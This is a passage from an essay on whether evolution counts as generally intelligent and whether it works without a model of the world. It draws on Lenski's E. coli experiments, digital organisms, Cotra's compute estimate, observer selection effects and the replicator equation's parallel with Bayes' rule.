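In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day his group moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a limited supply of glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The group freezes samples every 500 generations, so it can revive ancestors and restart evolution from any of those points.

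All twelve populations became much better at growing on glucose. The flasks also contain citrate, a potential food that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that for more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate, although each had undergone billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population had begun to use it, and that population grew several times larger.

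The necessary mutation may have been extremely rare, or it may have been an ordinary one that worked only after certain earlier mutations. To find out which, Blount and colleagues replayed evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the population's history. They found no citrate users among $8.4 \times 10^{12}$ cells of the original ancestor, and none among $9 \times 10^{12}$ cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve citrate use, which suggests that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

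Genetic analysis later explained the final step. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a second copy of the gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Evolution therefore reused an existing protein rather than producing a new one.

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) question how special this was. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Their result makes the citrate users look less improbable, but it fits well with the bit strings. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that could use a little citrate had to compete each day with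 cells that were already very good at using glucose. When there is little food except citrate, even a cell that uses it poorly has a large advantage. Changing the food changed the fitness landscape, and a search that had taken tens of thousands of generations took a few dozen.

### Digital organisms

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processing time. Researchers can list every genotype in a digital population and decide which intermediate steps are rewarded, which they can't do with living organisms in a flask. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used digital organisms to test whether a complex ability can evolve when simpler ones are rewarded first.

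Their ancestor was a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself and do nothing else useful. Programs that could perform any of nine logic functions on input numbers got extra processing time, and so copied themselves faster. Harder functions brought more time. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and shows where they agree. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, correctly combined.

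EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in which EQU earned the same reward but the eight simpler functions earned nothing. EQU evolved in none of them. This is the same comparison as the one with bit strings, except that the programs had to copy themselves and there was no target string, since many different programs can perform EQU.

No particular simpler function was essential, so there were several routes to EQU. The first programs to perform it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but from the original ancestor by many, a good number of which were also necessary. Some of these mutations were harmful when they appeared. The one-parent algorithm would have rejected them, because it never accepts a child worse than its parent. In a population, a slightly worse program can survive long enough to have a much better descendant.

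The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build complex functions out of simple ones. It is weaker evidence about what happens in nature, because the researchers chose which functions to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones.

Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Biological Intelligence through Artificial Intelligence and Radical Reimplementation*, doubt that fitness is always a good guide for a search. They describe computer experiments in which a search that rewarded robots only for behaving differently from earlier robots was often more effective at solving mazes and learning to walk on two legs than one that rewarded progress on the task. A search for higher fitness can get stuck at a local optimum, from which no series of improvements leads to anything better. They suggest, while acknowledging that the idea is controversial, that evolution may be better at accumulating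 new forms than at optimising. If they are right, changes that selection didn't favour at the time may have contributed a good deal to the evolution of brains.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

Even on a favorable fitness landscape, selection acquires information slowly. In a population of bacteria where every cell divides once per generation and only the fitter half of the offspring survives, the best genotype can at most double its share each generation. If it starts as one cell in 1,024, it needs at least ten generations to take over, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Picking out one possibility from 1,024 takes ten bits of information, so selection gains at most one bit per generation.

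If a fraction $p$ of the offspring survives, selection can gain at most $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Keeping the best quarter gives two bits, and keeping the best thousandth gives only about ten. Few species can withstand losing 999 of every thousand offspring, and many deaths are due to chance rather than genes, so the real gain is usually lower. A Bayesian reasoner does the same calculation when she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence.

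The same arithmetic applies to the bit strings. Each comparison of parent and child has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information. Finding a particular 100-bit string takes 100 bits. Even on the smooth hill, the algorithm needs about 1,070 evaluations to find it, so each gives less than a tenth of a bit on average. When only the full string scores, a failed attempt eliminates one candidate out of $10^{30}$ and gives about $10^{-30}$ bits.

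Sex raises the limit by recombining genes from different organisms. David MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), analysed populations in which the fitter half of the offspring survives and each correct bit adds to fitness. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of $10^8$ bits, that could be thousands of bits per generation. Recombination helps because two good mutations in different organisms can end up in the same descendant. Without it, one of them has to die out or arise again in the other's lineage. However, MacKay's result depends on the benefits of different genes adding up.

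### The computation behind a brain

Ajeya Cotra estimated the whole cost of evolving human brains in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system. She counted the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals living alongside them:

- The first neurons appeared up to a billion years ago, which is on the order of $10^{16}$ seconds.
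- About $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any moment. Most were tiny, so she took today's nematode worms, of which there may be $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$, as typical.
- Each performed the equivalent of about $10^4$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on a computer) per second.

Multiplying these gives $10^{41}$ operations. Every factor is uncertain, and the range for nematodes alone could move the answer by a factor of ten in either direction. Cotra counted only nervous systems. An engineer repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate bodies, food and predators, unless she found an environment that posed the same problems but took much less computation.

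However, evolution was not directed at producing human brains. Most of those $10^{41}$ operations took place in worms that were under no pressure to become more intelligent, so a search that selected for intelligence directly might need far fewer. The estimate is therefore more useful as a rough measure of the computation evolution used than of the computation needed to produce intelligence. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

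### Why success says so little

The estimate also assumes that the history of life on earth was typical, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012) warn against this in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence? Evolutionary Arguments and Selection Effects*. Any creature that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Suppose there are $10^{22}$ suitable planets and intelligent life evolves on one in $10^{20}$. About a hundred planets will then have observers, and all of them will find that every step needed for intelligence happened on their planet. They would find the same if intelligence evolved on one planet in ten. We therefore can't easily infer from our own existence how often intelligence evolves, and $10^{41}$ operations might normally produce nothing more intelligent than a worm.

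Shulman and Bostrom consider several replies, one of which depends on how observers should reason about their own existence. According to the *self-indication assumption*, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, there are vastly more observers than if it evolves on one in $10^{20}$, so our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about this assumption, partly because it also favours any theory of the universe simply for containing more people. According to its main rival, the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. The selection effect then still largely applies, as long as the universe is large enough for some observers to exist whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely.

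Other replies use evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they needn't share their planet with other clever animals, such as octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, so octopuses evolved much of their problem-solving ability separately from us. This suggests that the evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system isn't extremely unlikely. It doesn't show how likely the earlier steps shared by both lineages were, such as the origin of life or of neurons, or how likely the later step to human language was.

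Timing also gives some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose intelligence requires several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they will be spread out fairly evenly, however much they differ in difficulty. With $n$ such steps in a habitable period of length $T$, the time before each step and the time left after the last one all average $T/(n+1)$. If the earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, there is room for perhaps one such step between the first neurons and humans, but not for dozens. This doesn't limit how improbable a single step could be.

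Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these replies can answer the objection completely or in part, depending on which theory of observer selection is right. We know of one case in which evolution produced human-level intelligence, but we don't know how many times it failed. The experiments with bacteria and digital organisms don't have this problem, because researchers could count the failures: eleven of Lenski's twelve populations when Blount and colleagues reported the citrate users, and 27 of the 50 populations in which digital organisms could earn rewards for simpler functions.

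## Whether evolution is itself generally intelligent

The researchers could count failures in these experiments because they had defined success beforehand. Nobody defines success for wild organisms, so Premise 2, that evolution fulfils demanding goals, needs another account of evolution's goals.

### Whether evolution has goals

Evolution's goals might be the things it has produced, such as sight, but the loss of eyes in some cave fish suggests that an eye is at most a means to something else. When a Mexican river fish colonised dark caves, its descendants there lost their eyes over many generations. This would be a failure if eyes were a goal of evolution, but many biologists think it was an advantage, because eyes use energy and are useless in the dark.

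Natural selection can drive a population extinct, which counts against the proposal in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) that evolved systems have an implicit goal of persisting through time. In many species, a father's Y chromosome goes to his sons and his X to his daughters. The biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967) that a mutant Y chromosome can spread by disabling sperm that carry an X, because a male that carries it then has only sons, who all inherit it. Selection keeps favouring the mutant even as females become rarer each generation, until the population dies out and the chromosome disappears with it. The geneticist Terrence Lyttle eliminated caged populations of fruit flies in this way in the 1970s.

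This example fits better with the view that fitness is mere bookkeeping. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, takes this view in *An Alien God* (2007). He compares the spread of genes that make more copies of themselves to water flowing downhill. A biologist who gives a gene a fitness of 1.03 is recording how well it spreads, without supposing that evolution has a goal.

Treating fitness as a goal can also make success automatic. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that left the most offspring, then the fittest always win. If a landslide happened to kill every brown beetle and miss the green ones, the green beetles would count as fitter. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty avoided this in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979) by defining fitness as the number of offspring an organism can be *expected* to leave, given its traits and environment.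 The less fit variant can then win by luck, just as a fair coin can land on heads five times in a row. This gives evolution a standard it can fail to meet, but a process can be held to a standard without having a goal, as when an engineer measures how well a river drains a valley.

William James suggested a better test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). A system with a goal can reach the same end by different means when something blocks its way. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet stay pressed against a card that covers it, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, looks for a way over it. Populations of bacteria pass this test fairly well. When exposed to an antibiotic, some evolve an enzyme that destroys the drug, some evolve pumps that expel it, and others evolve changes in the molecule it attacks. A population therefore often behaves as if reproduction were its goal, and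 premise 2 is defensible in this thin sense. However, a river behind a dam also passes to some extent, since the water rises until it spills over the lowest point.

### What the agent would be

*An Alien God* argues that there are as many evolutions as there are reproducing populations. Fox genes compete with other fox genes and rabbit genes with other rabbit genes, so foxes become better at catching rabbits while rabbits become better at escaping. This is a problem for the view that evolution is *generally* intelligent. A single population has a fairly unified goal but has solved only some problems, since rabbits can't fly or breathe under water. The biosphere has solved an enormous number of problems but has no unified goal, because when a rabbit escapes, a fox loses a meal. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) describes a similar difficulty for an agent whose goal includes everything, since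 whatever it does for one part of its goal harms another.

A lineage followed through time may be a better candidate. A bat's ancestors lived and reproduced in the sea, then on land and then in the air. But we can pick out this lineage only in retrospect. If 1,024 people enter a knockout tournament of coin tossing, one of them will win ten rounds in a row, which isn't evidence that she is good at tossing coins. Natural selection, unlike the tournament, isn't pure luck, but a fair assessment of a lineage would still have to include the branches that died out.

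In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) uses the free energy principle to suggest that evolution may be intelligent. According to this theory, organisms stay alive by keeping what they observe in line with an internal model of their environment. They correct the model, seek the conditions it favours, and look for observations that will improve it. Erden suggests that these three activities are a plausible definition of intelligence. Since each organism keeps its own disorder low, living things as a whole do so too, and evolution, as the process that governs them, would also meet this definition.

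This argument treats organisms as though they affected one another only through their non-living surroundings, but they also do so directly, as when a fox bites a rabbit. It also attributes a property of a system to the process that governs the system. If every household in a town saves money, the town may be thrifty, but it does not follow that the laws of economics are thrifty. Erden calls the argument speculative and lets readers judge it for themselves.

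### Removing the boundary between agent and environment

Arjonilla and Kobayashi also think that evolution has no clear boundary, but they conclude that intelligence doesn't need one. They argue that people set such boundaries artificially and can't always do so, for example with groups of agents or robots that change shape. They propose treating agent and environment as an indivisible unit.

*Open Ended Intelligence* gives them some support. It objects to theories that take the division between agent and environment for granted, because it holds that general intelligence begins earlier, with the formation of agents and their problems. But a boundary can be unclear or temporary and still exist. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes an agent that is part of its environment and follows the same rules, yet still has its own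 inputs, outputs and internal state, and the size of that state limits what it can do. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) evaluates an agent by the consequences of its interventions, which it defines as what the agent sends out through a closed surface, so without a surface there would be no interventions to evaluate.

Almost anything counts as intelligent if there is no boundary on what belongs to the system being judged. A ball that rolls into a bowl has done nothing clever, but the ball and the bowl together reliably achieve the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. Similarly, a storm and a town could be treated as one system whose goal is to flatten the town. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that a system's components have no knowledge of its goal, and that observers choose which variables belong to the system so that a goal appears.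 If observers can draw the system however they like and name the goal after seeing the outcome, every outcome fulfils a goal.

A theory can merge agent and environment without reaching this result. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, "space-time embedded intelligence", in which the environment computes the agent and can replace it with a different one at every step. They wanted a more realistic theory than the one behind AIXI, which assumes perfect memory and an agent that can't modify itself, as *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) explains. But Orseau and Ring keep a utility function, a rule that scores each possible history, so some histories are failures. Arjonilla and Kobayashi could do the same, but to specify evolution's utility function they would still need to establish what its goals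 are.

### The verdict under each definition

If intelligence is goal fulfilment, evolution qualifies once we grant that reproduction is its goal. Rivers and crystals may qualify too. A river reaches the sea across complicated terrain, and the molecules in a slowly cooling liquid can settle into a very low-energy arrangement out of an astronomical number of possible ones. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) accepts that intelligence in some form is a property of all systems, including physical ones. But he adds that natural physical systems don't make goals, choose between paths or correct their errors, which are distinctions that Premise 1 doesn't make.

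Defenders of premise 1 could reply that a river reaches only one goal, while general intelligence requires reaching many. The same objection applies to evolution if its only goal is reproduction, and the cave fish suggest that sight and flight are means to reproduction rather than further goals. Evolution has a stronger claim to general intelligence if breadth means reaching one goal in many environments, because organisms reproduce in deserts, hot springs and the deep sea, and rivers do nothing comparable.

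Legg and Hutter's measure requires an agent that takes in observations and rewards and sends out actions. Legg and Hutter explain that the agent always tries to maximise reward, but testers can set any task by choosing what earns it, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats. Nobody does this for wild organisms, but breeders can. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the composition of its kernels. They set opposite goals for the same original population, breeding one line for high oil content and another for low. After about a hundred generations, the high-oil kernels contained around 20% oil, up from less than 5%, and the low-oil kernels had almost none.

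A bred population could therefore be an agent on this measure. Each new generation would be its action, and the breeder would use the reward to decide how many offspring to allow each plant. However, its score would be low in many environments. On Legg and Hutter's playground slide, the rewards halve every round. If the population makes one move per generation and rests for ten generations before it evolves to climb, the most it can still earn is about 0.0003, compared with 1/3 at the start. Evolution can't search between moves, when time isn't counted, because it tests its candidates by letting them live. Legg and Hutter also remark that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without requiring much intelligence.

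Chollet's measure gives evolution a very low score. Evolution starts with almost no prior knowledge, which counts in its favour, but it needs an enormous amount of experience to acquire a skill, as it did when the bacteria in Lenski's flasks evolved the ability to use citrate. A definition based on efficiency therefore doesn't count evolution as generally intelligent.

### The case for evolution's intelligence

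People who call evolution intelligent usually start with its products. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) observes that no other known process has produced systems as cognitively complex as evolution has. Leslie Orgel, a chemist who studied the origin of life, used the rule "Evolution is cleverer than you are" to warn biologists against dismissing an organism's features as pointless or badly designed.

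Engineers have had similar experiences. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. Some parts of the chip had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects that a human designer would have ignored or tried to suppress.

Orgel's rule is good advice, but it compares the result of billions of years of selection with a biologist's first guess. A search doesn't have to be clever to find something that no person would have thought of. A thief who tries every combination will eventually open a safe that an expert couldn't open in an hour.

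David Fogel, a pioneer of evolutionary computation, argued from a definition instead. In *Evolutionary Computation* (1995), he called a system intelligent if it generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments, and he included evolving species, with survival as their goal. His definition is reasonable and resembles Legg and Hutter's. But the mutant Y chromosome is a problem for it, because selection within a species can favour a gene that makes the species extinct.

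### The case against

Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses standard results from population genetics to show how limited natural selection is. If the carriers of a gene have $1+s$ times as many children as other organisms, then in a population of $N$ the gene takes about

$$\frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

generations to spread to everyone. With a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, this is 768 generations. Most such genes never get that far. A new beneficial mutation has a probability of only about $2s$ of spreading, so one with a 3% advantage disappears about 94% of the time.

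Adaptations with several interdependent parts are harder for evolution to produce. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its probability of spreading is about 0.1%. So A usually has to become common for some other reason before B can spread. A programmer can foresee that two parts will work together, so she can write both even if each is useless alone.

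The human retina illustrates evolution's lack of foresight. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap, which causes the blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres run behind these cells. Reversing our light-sensitive cells without also rerouting the nerves would cause blindness, and natural selection can't favour a harmful change for its later benefits. Populations sometimes cross a valley in the fitness landscape by chance, as the digital organisms did when harmful mutations survived long enough to become useful, but a deep valley usually stops them.

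Yudkowsky also argues that separate populations can't learn from each other. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes gain nothing from it. Finally, evolution usually ends in extinction. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that more than 99% of all species that ever lived have died out. Although some of these left descendants that we classify as new species, and others died in disasters that no adaptation could have helped them survive, this is still a poor record for a process whose goal is supposed to be survival.

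### Replies to the case against

Populations can learn from each other to some extent by exchanging genes. Bacteria can pass genes directly to other species through horizontal gene transfer, which is one way that antibiotic resistance spreads. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes the earliest forms of life as changing through a "communal exchange of innovations" rather than through natural selection. Transfer is rare in animals, though smelt appear to have got an antifreeze gene from herring. The recipient also gets whatever gene happens to arrive, useful or not, whereas a programmer can look for the code she needs and adapt it before she runs it.

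Past selection can also make up for some of the missing foresight. According to the World Economic Forum article, taller animals evolve much more easily if one mutation lengthens all the legs than if each leg needs its own, because animals with uneven legs may be worse off. Past selection helps in this way with new problems that resemble old ones, but it hasn't corrected the flaw in the retina.

Arjonilla and Kobayashi reply that slowness is not a defect, because a slow search that succeeds has still fulfilled its goal. But they make an exception when the number of attempts is limited, which it usually is. Suppose a new disease makes a population of 1,000 shrink by a tenth each generation, and one birth in 100,000 has a mutation that would save the population. About 10,000 organisms will live before the population dies out (1,000 + 900 + 810 and so on), so the probability that the mutation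 appears is only about 10%. A larger population would have a much better chance. Slowness is therefore a defect for any population whose environment can become hostile, because the population may go extinct before the search succeeds.

Defenders can answer that extinct species are only failed attempts, like a writer's discarded drafts. This is reasonable if the agent is the whole biosphere, since life has continued for billions of years despite the losses. But the biosphere has no unified goal. And a writer learns from a bad draft what to change in the next one, whereas the rivals that may take over an extinct species' territory inherit no record of what went wrong.

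### Producing intelligence without having it

Evolution therefore counts as generally intelligent only under a definition broad enough to include rivers, or under a very generous reading of a narrower definition. The claim that evolution can *produce* general intelligence is much easier to support, because evolution produced humans.

A process without goals can produce goal-directed things. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013) gives a toy model in which organisms evolve a feedback process that controls how much random change they undergo. A similar process within an organism's lifetime could lead to goal-directed behaviour. A contribution to *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) calls natural selection "particularly unintelligent" and argues that evolution gains foresight only when intelligent organisms begin to guide it.

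The goals that evolved minds pursue can also differ from what selection favours. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky remarks that a human engineer who had invented a mind capable of reasoning about consequences would have told it to maximise its genetic fitness. People instead evolved desires for things such as fatty food and sex, which used to increase fitness, and later invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. If natural selection had a goal, it did not produce that goal in the most capable planners that evolved.

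If evolution produces general intelligence but isn't itself generally intelligent, it is not a counterexample to the claim that every general intelligence needs internal models. Evolution could lack such models even if the minds it produces need them. Opponents of internal models can still say that intelligent minds can appear without anyone designing them. Those who prefer the broad definition can still call evolution intelligent, but they have to establish premise 3, that it works without a model.

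## Whether evolution works without a model of the world

The simplest argument for premise 3 is that no step in natural selection involves foresight. When a cell in a snowshoe hare copies its DNA, the errors it makes don't depend on what next winter will be like. Selection depends only on what has already happened. A hare that a lynx has caught will have no more young, while one that escaped may have several.

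There are mathematical and biological objections to the view that evolution works without a model of the world. The equation for natural selection has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs given evidence, so some researchers think that populations make inferences. Past selection can also affect what new variations appear, which looks like learning from experience.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

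Suppose a population contains $n_i$ organisms of type $i$, and each leaves $w_i$ offspring on average before it dies. If we ignore mutation and chance, the next generation contains $n_i w_i$ organisms of that type. Dividing by the size of the next generation gives the type's new share of the population, $x_i'$:

$$x_i' = \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_k n_k w_k} = x_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

The last expression comes from dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by the current population size. Here $x_i$ is the type's current share and $\bar{w}$ is the population's mean fitness, found by multiplying each type's share by its fitness and adding the results. The formula is the replicator equation in discrete time. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean and shrinks if it is below.

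If three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their members leave 1, 2 and 4 offspring each, the mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9. After one generation, the shares are 0.5/1.9, 0.6/1.9 and 0.8/1.9, or about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, so the rarest type has become the most common.

Now suppose a doctor thinks that her patient has illness A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She notices a rash, which appears in 10% of people with A, 20% of people with B and 40% of people with C. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis $H_i$ after evidence $E$:

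$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(E \mid H_k)}$$

The doctor's new probabilities are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, the same as the population's new shares, because 10%, 20% and 40% are in the same ratio as 1, 2 and 4. The population's current shares correspond to the doctor's prior probabilities, fitness to the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the next generation's shares to her revised probabilities. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed this match.

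### Whether a population has beliefs

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes that natural selection is a kind of inference, because any process with a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition. He also thinks natural selection includes a generative model, which predicts the outcome of an "experiment" in the world and changes when the outcome is surprising. If he is right, premise 3 is false.

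But many processes follow the replicator equation without involving any inference. Suppose someone keeps 50% of her savings in one account, 30% in another and 20% in a third, and the balances grow by factors of 1, 2 and 4. The accounts then hold about 26%, 32% and 42% of her savings. Iacovacci (2026) makes the same objection in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, arguing that the equation describes proportional growth in general and that much of what grows this way isn't reasoning.

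Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not that evolution is Bayesian. In his blog post *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), he calls Bayes' rule "a very limited special case" of the equation. In nature, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, as when predators overlook fish of a rare colour. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, the probability of a rash given illness C doesn't depend on how likely the doctor thinks illness A is. Shalizi adds that several models of habit formation also lead to the replicator equation, since they too amount to doing more of what has worked.

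Fernando and colleagues raise a similar problem about the Price equation, another general description of selection. George Price meant it to apply far beyond biology, and his model of selection can be drawn as a row of beakers holding different amounts of liquid. The equation relates the change in a trait to the trait's link with success, but doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the change. It can therefore describe both a process that has beliefs and one that doesn't.

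The doctor and the population differ mainly in where their numbers come from. The doctor's hypothesis that the patient has illness C implies a 40% chance of a rash, which she can work out before she meets the patient. Thick fur could be treated as a hypothesis that the winter will be cold, but the hare contains no record of how many offspring to expect in a cold winter or a mild one. That number depends on how the hare fares in its environment, and it isn't settled until the hare's life is over. The population ends up with the shares that a Bayesian would calculate, although no part of it has calculated anything.

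*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes models in which the replicator equation performs the Bayesian update from models in which the players do. In the second kind, a player in a repeated game might infer an opponent's strategy from its past moves. This estimate can be wrong, so the player has a representation, but selection acts on these players in the usual way. Similarly, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, describe evolving organisms as predicting their environment. Even if every organism does this, it doesn't follow that evolution uses their predictions to produce the next mutation.

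### What mutation does to the comparison

The replicator equation leaves out mutation, the source of new variants. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, added mutation and found that the equation then matches part of a method for tracking something that changes while unobserved. A coastguard might use this method to follow a ship in fog. Between radar echoes, she spreads her probabilities over the places the ship could have reached, and when an echo arrives, she revises them by Bayes' rule. Mutation corresponds to spreading the probabilities, which statisticians call the prediction step, and selection corresponds to revising them.

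The prediction step in the mathematics can include a model of how the world changes, but ordinary mutation doesn't supply one. The coastguard predicts using what she knows about how ships move, whereas mutation rates depend mostly on the chemistry of copying DNA. If winters were becoming milder, a forecaster would shift her probabilities towards thinner fur, but mutations would go on making some hares' fur thicker and others' thinner, just as they did when winters were cold.

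Iacovacci proposes that evolution is closer to a series of experiments than to Bayesian learning. A mutant child and its unmutated parent are like a treated patient and an untreated one, and mutation assigns the treatment at random. For asexual organisms in a constant environment, he divides the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\tau]}{\bar{w}}$$

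Selection contributes $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\bar{w}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance in fitness within the population. For the three types above this is 1.29/1.9, so selection alone raises mean fitness by 0.68, from 1.9 to about 2.58. Mutation contributes the rest. Here $\tau$ is the average effect of a type's possible mutations, weighted by how often they occur, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population.

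Mutations that affect fitness are more often harmful than helpful, so mutation alone usually lowers a population's average fitness. Populations improve because selection more than makes up for this loss. If an accurate forecast guided mutation, mutation would tend to raise fitness.

An experimenter can learn from a failure, but a lethal mutation leaves no record in the survivors' DNA and can occur just as often in the next generation.

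### The genome as a record of past environments

Evolution's successes do leave information about past environments in genes. For example, snowshoe hares inherit a tendency to turn white in autumn as the days get shorter, before much snow has fallen. This tendency spread because short days came before snow for many generations, and hares that changed colour in time were more likely to survive.

This information also meets the two conditions for a representation that the thermostat's metal strip failed. It guides the hare when there is no snow, and it can be wrong, as when the snow arrives late and a white hare stands out against brown ground.

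However, it is the hare that uses this record, not the evolutionary search. The record would threaten premise 3 only if it guided the search by affecting which variations appear next, and genes for coat colour don't do that.

Past selection can have this kind of influence through development. Mutations change genes, but selection acts on the bodies that genes help to build, and some changes to a body are far easier to produce than others. Mutations often make a mammal's legs a little longer or shorter, but hardly ever give it a working fifth leg. Biologists call a population's ability to produce useful variation its *evolvability*. If past selection has shaped development, mutations could be random in the genes and still produce certain bodies more often than others.

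It isn't obvious how selection could improve evolvability, since the benefits come only later. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) notes that, on the conventional view, evolution cannot prepare organisms for an environment their lineage has never encountered.

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue instead that evolution, like learning, can build up knowledge of past experience through small improvements. They argue that this might explain how evolvability evolves.

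The comparison depends on genes regulating each other. The product of one gene can switch another on or off, so the genes form a network, and mutations can strengthen or weaken its connections. A simple way to train a neural network is to strengthen the connection between two units whenever they are active together. Psychologists call this Hebbian learning, after Donald Hebb.

Selection can have the same effect on genes. Suppose the environment favours animals with both horns and a thick skull. Selection then tends to keep a mutation that makes the horn gene help switch on the skull gene, because the mutation makes the two traits appear together more reliably. If the environment later favours animals with neither trait, the connection still helps, because the traits also disappear together. It is a disadvantage only when the environment favours one trait without the other. Over many environments,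 the strength of the connection comes to reflect how often selection favoured the two traits together.

In this way a lineage can store a pattern that no single environment contained. Watson, Wagner and colleagues examined how selection alters such links between traits in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014). Watson later described the result as a memory of bodies that were fit in the past.

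### A simulation of learned variation

Recalling an old body helps if an old environment returns, but a new environment may need a body that has never existed. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested whether evolved gene networks could also produce suitable new bodies.

Each simulated organism had a gene network that turned an embryonic pattern into an adult resembling an insect. The adult had four body parts, each controlled by four traits. Of the 16 possible versions of a part, only two were ever useful, such as a complete pair of front wings or none. Different combinations of useful parts gave a class of eight bodies. (The researchers ignored the exact opposites of these eight.)

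The population evolved in environments that favoured only three of the eight bodies, and the favoured body changed after a fixed number of generations. An organism's fitness depended on how closely its body matched the one currently favoured. Mutations altered the embryonic pattern and, by much smaller amounts, the connections between genes.

Afterwards, the researchers froze the connections and started development from random embryonic patterns. No selection took place during this test, so any preference for certain bodies had to come from the network. The results depended on how evolution had gone:

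| Conditions during evolution | Bodies that the network then produced |
|---|---|
| Target changed every 2 generations | One compromise body that was never a target |
| Target changed every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changed every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new combinations of their parts |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | Mostly past targets, but new combinations more often |
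| Every 20,000 generations, with a penalty on strong connections | Similar to the result with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with an equal penalty on every connection | All eight bodies in the class |

These results resemble overfitting in machine learning, where a network with many connections can memorise its examples, including their accidental features, and then do badly on new ones. Without noise or penalties, the simulated populations at first became better suited to both past and unseen environments, but then became worse suited to the unseen ones as they continued to adapt to the past ones. Penalising every connection forced the network to keep only the links within each body part, which were the same in all eight bodies.

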